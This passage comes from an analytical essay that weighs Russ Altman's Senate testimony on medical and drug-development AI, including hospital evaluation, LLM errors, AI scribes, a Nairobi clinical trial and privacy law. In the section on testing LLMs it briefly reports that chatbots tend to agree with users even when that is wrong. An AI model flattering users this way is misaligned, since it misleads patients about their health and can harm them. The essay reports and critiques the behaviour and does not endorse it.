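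Scale is a harder problem. The team that Callahan and colleagues describe could complete one stage of one assessment per month, or at most four full three-stage assessments a year. The number of AI devices authorized by the FDA grew by about 450 between August 2024 and December 2025, or roughly 30 a month. No hospital needs to consider them all, but most have nothing like Stanford's data science team. The paper also puts the cost of integrating a single model into hospital work at over $200,000, which smaller hospitals have to spread over far fewer patients.

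Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy and one of the paper's authors, doubts that voluntary reviews will be enough. In an interview published by Duff-Brown (2026), in *SHP Launches Podcast on Questions Reshaping Health Policy*, she said that evaluating and monitoring these tools is "expensive and tricky", and she found it hard to imagine every hospital doing it without a legal requirement. *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for Guardrails* (Handler, 2025) reports that Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, went further and said that no US health system can currently validate an AI algorithm once it is in use. That may be too harsh on Stanford, which does monitor its tools, but it is a fair warning about other US health systems.

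A legal requirement has risks too. Coleman (2026), in *Generalization Uncertainty*, accepts that many devices lack good clinical evidence, but warns against slowing progress or "mandating an ineffective remedy". If the law required a full FURM assessment everywhere, a small rural hospital might fill in the forms without the expertise to answer the questions properly, or give up on AI that could help its patients.

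Sharing the work of evaluation would help hospitals. Stanford gives away its simulation software and templates, but the interviews and financial analyses still need skilled people. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, call for shared standards, and the FURM team supports a national network of laboratories that would test AI tools. Such a laboratory could run one large trial for many hospitals, and each hospital could then do a silent test and monitor the tool afterwards. "Necessary" is the best supported of Altman's three adjectives, and "scalable" is the least supported unless someone other than the hospital pays for much of the work.

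### What a doctor needs in order to trust an output

Altman has said little about opacity. In 2017, he listed explaining a model's output among the technical challenges. In the testimony, he said only that computer scientists working on drugs must understand the "critical need for transparency in life-or-death decisions". "Transparency" could mean giving a reason for each output or being open about how developers trained and tested the model. He didn't say whether a doctor should reject an accurate tool whose output can't be explained.

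Nigam Shah, another Stanford professor and a co-author of the FURM paper, argues more firmly in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021) that models don't need to be interpretable to be useful. Medicine offers some support for this, since doctors have long prescribed drugs that trials showed to be helpful, even when nobody fully understood how they worked. But the comparison only holds for AI devices that have been tested in trials, and for most devices there is no public evidence of any.

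An explanation can also help a doctor spot an individual error, which an accuracy figure can't do. A doctor who knows that a tool is right 95% of the time still doesn't know which one of 20 cases it got wrong. If a program marks where it detects bleeding on a scan, the radiologist can look there and dismiss a smudge in seconds. A sepsis score that lists heart rate and age as its reasons gives a doctor much less to check, and it may sound convincing even when it is wrong.

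Proof of accuracy should come first, and an explanation is most useful when the doctor can compare it with something visible. Explanations also matter for a practical reason, since even an accurate tool doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it because they can't follow it.

### Where AI enters drug development

A mistake by a hospital's AI tool can affect a patient the same day. Mistaken predictions in early drug discovery tend to waste money and time before they can hurt anyone, because a new drug usually has to go through laboratory tests and clinical trials to give the FDA evidence that it is safe and works.

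Altman divides drug development into four stages and sees a use for AI in each. Scientists first work out what goes wrong to cause a disease. They then look for a target, often a protein, that a drug could act on. Next they refine a treatment, and finally they test it, starting with computer simulations and ending with trials in people. His laboratory has built systems that predict which drugs will act on which targets, find new uses for approved drugs, and look for genetic markers that predict who will respond well to a medicine.

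People often ask Altman whether AI has discovered a new drug yet, and he told the senators that this "is not the right question". He would rather ask whether people are using AI appropriately and strategically to create drugs faster, and he says they are. He has a point, because developing a drug takes many steps and many people, so an AI system that contributes to one step hasn't discovered the drug on its own.

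However, his own question is much easier to answer with a yes. He gave no figures for time or money saved, or for drugs that succeeded in trials. Speeding up one step may also matter less than it seems. If finding a candidate drug took four years and testing it took eight (round numbers for illustration), an AI system that halved the search time would shorten the whole process from twelve years to ten. It would not make candidates less likely to fail in trials unless it also picked better ones. Altman said the high failure rate is a main reason drugs are slow and expensive to develop, so a fair test of AI would be whether more of its candidates succeed.

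According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, biological datasets are often incomplete and skewed, and often contain more measured variables than samples. If researchers check 20,000 genes for a link with response to a drug, and none has any real effect, about 1,000 will still appear linked at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A model trained on a few hundred patients can easily pick up such coincidences, so researchers need to test its predictions on separate data before working on them for years.

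### Altman's proposals and the FDA

This is the practical argument for Altman's recommendation to Congress that biologists and clinicians be trained to validate and audit AI predictions as well as use them. Computer scientists would learn how drug development works. He also asked for better data sharing and for public money for computing and research. University and government laboratories often can't afford the computing power that modern AI needs, and he argued that they are the ones that study rare diseases and other conditions that industry overlooks.

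Altman also wants the FDA to have people who can judge the new kinds of evidence he expects AI to produce about whether drugs are safe and effective. He recommended partnerships with universities and cited one he helps lead, the FDA-supported Center of Excellence in Regulatory Science and Innovation. His group has worked with FDA scientists there on AI tools for reviewing drugs.

Altman disclosed this role to the senators, but he was still recommending support for the kind of centre he runs. His experience there is a good reason to listen to him on what the FDA lacks, but weaker evidence that university partnerships are the best remedy. He didn't compare them with hiring more specialists at the agency. The centre also brings the regulator and the industry together. Its January 2026 summit had panels of FDA leaders and of drug company leaders, and one on using AI to overcome barriers to drug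 development, according to UCSF-Stanford CERSI.

The FDA had begun to build its own AI capacity before Altman testified. Its drug centre merged three AI groups into a single council in 2024, and in June 2025 the agency launched Elsa, a generative AI tool that helps staff review trial plans and scientific evaluations, according to IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor. By May 2026, the agency reported that over 80% of staff were using generative AI, up from 1% in early 2025. These figures measure how many staff use AI, but not whether reviewers can spot a flawed AI prediction in a drug application, which is the skill Altman asked for.

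FDA guidance on AI in drug development also leaves out pure drug discovery. That is reasonable as long as trials catch the mistakes, but the guidance therefore doesn't cover much of the work Altman described to the senators. The agency has also asked for advice on regulating medical devices that use generative AI. Sixteen Stanford scholars, including Langlotz, Mello and Shah but not Altman, responded in October 2026, according to the Stanford HAI page *Russ Altman's Testimony Before the U.S. Senate Committee*.

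## Language models for doctors and patients

In August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT appeared, more than 100 researchers, including Altman, published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford-led report on the technology behind today's chatbots. The report uses the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many jobs. The best-known kind is the large language model (LLM), which learns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions and write or summarize documents.

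The healthcare section was mostly a forecast that foundation models would summarize records for doctors, answer patients' questions and help researchers develop drugs. It also described difficulties in combining text with scans and laboratory data, explaining outputs, meeting privacy and safety laws, and coping with new situations such as a new disease. Elsewhere, the report warned that products inherit the defects of the foundation model they are built on. Ten hospitals that buy ten different products could therefore have the same defect in all of them if the vendors use the same model.

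### Why an LLM is harder to test than an image classifier

A program that looks for bleeding on a scan produces one number, which researchers can compare with a radiologist's label. An LLM produces text, and a medical question can have many good and bad answers, so someone has to judge each one. Advice about a painkiller might be right for most people but leave out the warning for patients with kidney disease, and two doctors could reasonably disagree about how serious the omission is.

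Long outputs also leave more room for mistakes. If a visit note contains 20 statements and each has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that the whole note is right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A vendor could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy for a tool that makes an error in nearly one in five notes.

These errors are hard to spot because they read as smoothly as everything else. An LLM builds its text by repeatedly picking a likely next word, and a likely sentence can be false. Researchers call such errors hallucinations. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* gives examples that include wrong drug doses and invented symptoms in a clinical note. In 2024, a co-founder of the clinical AI firm Mendel, which had an interest in finding fault with general models, told MDedge about summaries that listed "no known drug allergies"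 for patients who had such allergies. A doctor who trusted that line could prescribe a dangerous drug.

A language model's citations help only if someone reads the sources. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes a case in which a model's answer was about one type of defibrillator, but the source it cited mentioned only another type, which uses lower currents. That research is now old, and newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a tester still has to check that a source exists and that it supports the claim.

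Two people with the same illness may also get different advice from a chatbot if one types "I have chest pain" and the other types "my chest pain is just heartburn, isn't it?" Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who studies AI, has discussed how these systems tend to agree with users even when that is a mistake, according to Stanford Medicine. Because wording can change the answer and many chatbots pick words partly at random, testers have to try several phrasings of each question and repeat each one. Vendors also update their models often, so by the time researchers publish a trial, hospitals may be using a newer model that nobody has tested in the same way.

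### AI scribes

Altman spoke most confidently to the Senate about one use of LLMs, the AI scribe, which records a clinic visit and drafts the physician's note. He said early pilots had shown that scribes "significantly reduce the burden of after-hours documentation work" and improve the relationship between doctors and patients.

He cited a Stanford pilot by Shah, Devon-Sand and colleagues (2024), in which 48 physicians used an AI scribe for three months. Among the 38 who completed surveys before and after, scores for workload and burnout fell substantially, but the pilot had no comparison group. It is reasonable evidence that doctors liked the scribe, but weaker evidence about the doctor-patient relationship because the researchers didn't survey patients.

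Stronger evidence on whether AI scribes save doctors time came the next year. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians at UCLA to one of two scribes or to neither. One scribe cut the time spent on each note by about 10% compared with the control group, and the other made no clear difference. The physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

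Stanford's experience since the pilot has been similar. Christopher Sharp, the hospital's chief medical information officer, told Scientific American's *The AI scribe that lets doctors stop typing and start listening* that he had expected doctors to go home sooner or see more patients. Instead, they spent much of the time they saved reviewing and editing the drafts, though their mental load was lighter. Sharp described listening to a patient talk about her sister's death while the scribe recorded the family medical history that came up.

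Altman's claim about attention is therefore better supported than his claim about hours. Sharp also said that the scribe makes far fewer errors than it did at first, but this may lead doctors to check its notes less closely. A doctor who finds a mistake in every fifth note will probably read the next one carefully. If mistakes turn up once in 200 notes, reading that carefully at the end of a long day takes unusual discipline, and the rare error is more likely to stay in the record.

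### Explaining results and estimating risk

In 2023, Altman told Stanford Medicine that LLMs "may revolutionize our ability to explain to patients their diagnosis, prognosis and treatment" in plain English. In his testimony, he said that "specialized medical LLMs" could explain lab results or estimate a patient's likelihood of developing a disease. He added that physicians "are often not as good as we think" at explaining complex conditions.

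The lab-result tool Altman cited helps doctors share results with patients by writing a draft. A doctor who reads the draft can catch a misleading sentence before it frightens a patient, which makes the tool much safer than a chatbot that answers patients directly.

For disease risk, he cited a paper in Nature by Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. Their model, Delphi-2M, uses the design of a GPT language model but is trained on people's medical histories instead of ordinary text. It predicts which diagnosis is likely to come next and when, much as an LLM predicts the next word. It covers more than 1,000 diseases, about as accurately as existing models for single diseases.

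Delphi-2M can hardly be called an LLM, since it can't explain anything to a patient. It also needs different tests from a model that writes explanations. Doctors have to check whether an explanation is true, and patients have to show that they understood it. Researchers check risk estimates for calibration, meaning that if the model gives 1,000 people a 10% risk, about 100 of them should develop the disease.

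Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on data from about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, which also supplied the data for Altman's POPDx. They then tested the model on 1.9 million people in Denmark. This was a large external validation, but Britain and Denmark are both rich European countries with public health systems, and the test measured the model's predictions, not whether people who learn their risk stay healthier.

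### The Nairobi trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured what happened to patients when 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, used AI Consult. Patients at these clinics mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. As the officer types, AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. According to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a yellow signal led one officer to listen to the heart of a four-month-old who seemed to have a cold, and a specialist confirmed a heart problem.

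The researchers randomized 103 officers, not individual patients, because an officer who used the tool for one patient might apply its advice to the next. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or symptoms that didn't clear up.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. Michigan Public described the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease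 in treatment failures, which readers could easily take to mean that fewer patients in the AI group got worse.

The tool did improve the notes. A panel of Kenyan family physicians graded 2,000 visits, and the odds that they approved of the recorded diagnosis were 74% higher with AI, with a similar result for treatment plans. But the panel graded what officers wrote, and a tool that prompts for missing details will make notes look better even if the care is the same. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference on more specific measures, including correct antibiotic use and diagnosis of high blood pressure.

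The panel reviewed 1,000 of the outputs that came with red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Independent reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 hospitalizations and deaths to the tool, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

In Nairobi, officers' failure to follow AI advice was more common than the overreliance that people often worry about. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 of the 1,000 red-alert cases, and the panel considered their decision whether to follow it unjustified in 716. So in at least 521 cases, officers ignored the advice or followed only part of it, and the panel found that unjustified. Since the panel approved of over 90% of the advice, better use of the tool might have helped more patients.

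The trial does not rule out a modest benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, because treatment rarely fails in primary care. Mateen is also chief AI officer of PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, and is working to spread the tool to other countries. The tool costs four cents a patient, so even a small benefit could justify using it. The clinics were private and urban and already audited their care, so the effect could be larger where standards are lower. It could also be larger with a newer model than GPT-4o.

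### Specialized or general models

In the testimony, Altman said the big AI companies' general-purpose tools were powerful but sometimes poorly suited to "detailed biological reasoning" and to combining complex data. He was arguing for specialized systems in drug discovery, and he also favoured specialized LLMs for patients.

For work with text, that preference was already doubtful in 2023. Med-PaLM 2, a language model Google had adapted to medicine, scored 86.5% on a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. Nori and colleagues (2023) then reported in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* that GPT-4, a general model, scored 90.2% without extra medical training. They gave it worked examples and combined several attempts at each answer.

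Exam questions, like image classification tasks, each have one right answer. OpenAI's HealthBench instead measures how models perform in realistic clinical conversations, as Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* (2026) explains. This benchmark is closer to what patients and doctors do, but OpenAI also sells the models it tests with it.

By 2026, the distinction between general and medical models had blurred. AI Consult is a general model given instructions about its role and Kenya's treatment guidelines, so it is specialized in use but not in training. In January, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare, which let people connect their medical records to the companies' chatbots. A hospital choosing a tool to explain lab results has little reason to insist on a model trained only for medicine. It should care more about whether the tool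 can access the right records and whether anyone has tested it on that task.

Altman's preference is better supported where the data aren't mainly text. Delphi-2M was trained on hundreds of thousands of medical histories, and his group's model of the CYP2D6 gene was trained on DNA and laboratory measurements. But general models have improved greatly since he testified in 2025, so his remark about biological reasoning may not apply to today's tools.

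### Patients and general chatbots

Fierce Healthcare reported that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. By July 2026, OpenAI put the number at 300 million, according to Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected* (2026). Altman compared this to the way people have long used search engines. People use both for the same reasons, but a chatbot gives a single answer based on the user's description of the problem instead of a page of competing sources. If the description leaves out the important symptom, the answer may be wrong even when the model has extensive medical knowledge.

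For *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When language models were given the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in only about a third of cases, no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now outdated, but the gap arose largely because people left out details or missed the right suggestion in the conversation. A more knowledgeable model would fix that only if it also asked better questions.

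An AI model may hold more medical information than any doctor, but patients need advice that fits their own case, and a doctor can examine them and notice what they haven't mentioned. This makes some recent claims look too simple, such as the one by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, that AI can offer patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Landi, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*).

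A chatbot can also misjudge good care. Doctors often prescribe drugs for conditions the FDA hasn't approved them for, when the evidence supports it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence* points out that a general-purpose LLM may flag such a prescription as an error. A worried patient might then stop taking a drug they need.

Altman did not discuss LLM errors or overreliance in the 2023 statement or the testimony. His general remedy is to have a hospital team review each tool, which can't do much about chatbots that patients use at home, because the hospital didn't choose them. He told the senators that patients were already doing this, but none of his four recommendations to Congress dealt with it.

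### What the law protects

The privacy law HIPAA binds healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them, so a lab result is protected while a hospital holds it, but the copy that a patient uploads to a consumer chatbot largely falls outside the law. Federal rules now require hospitals to make records easy for patients to download and transfer. Ajunwa, Parikh and Cohen warn of privacy violations and discrimination in *When Patients Share Everything With an AI Chatbot* (2026).

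An article shared by the privacy group EPIC, *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), goes further and overstates the case by asserting that OpenAI's terms of service alone govern the data. The Future of Privacy Forum lists several other laws that may apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, a separate federal rule covers breaches of health data, and some states, including California and Washington, have their own health privacy laws. Regulators may be able to act against a company that promises to store medical records separately and doesn't. But protection depends on where the user lives and what the company has promised, and most people won't know how well they are covered when they upload their records.

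The protection for a medical history pasted into a chatbot can depend on who pastes it. A doctor is still bound by HIPAA, and Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026) advises providers to make sure they have a business associate agreement for the exact version of the product they use. This agreement makes the vendor responsible for protecting the data. A patient who pastes in the same history is usually covered only by the product's consumer terms.

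In 2026, the Senate committee that had heard Altman's testimony took up this gap. Thomas Keane, the official in charge of health information technology, told it that he didn't think his department could regulate data that patients had agreed to release, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers raise questions about security of health data shared with AI tools* (2026). Bill Cassidy, the committee's chairman, suggested a pop-up to warn users that their uploaded data could be used for marketing unless they refused.

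A warning would help people who read it, but they would have to judge a risk that companies can change later by rewriting their terms. The de-identified datasets that Altman recommended to Congress would not solve this problem either, since a chatbot account usually belongs to an identifiable person and the records are useful to that person because they are theirs. Rules that limit what any company may do with health data, whoever supplied it, would protect patients better. They could also cover relatives, whose illnesses often appear in a patient's family history and who never agreed to the upload.
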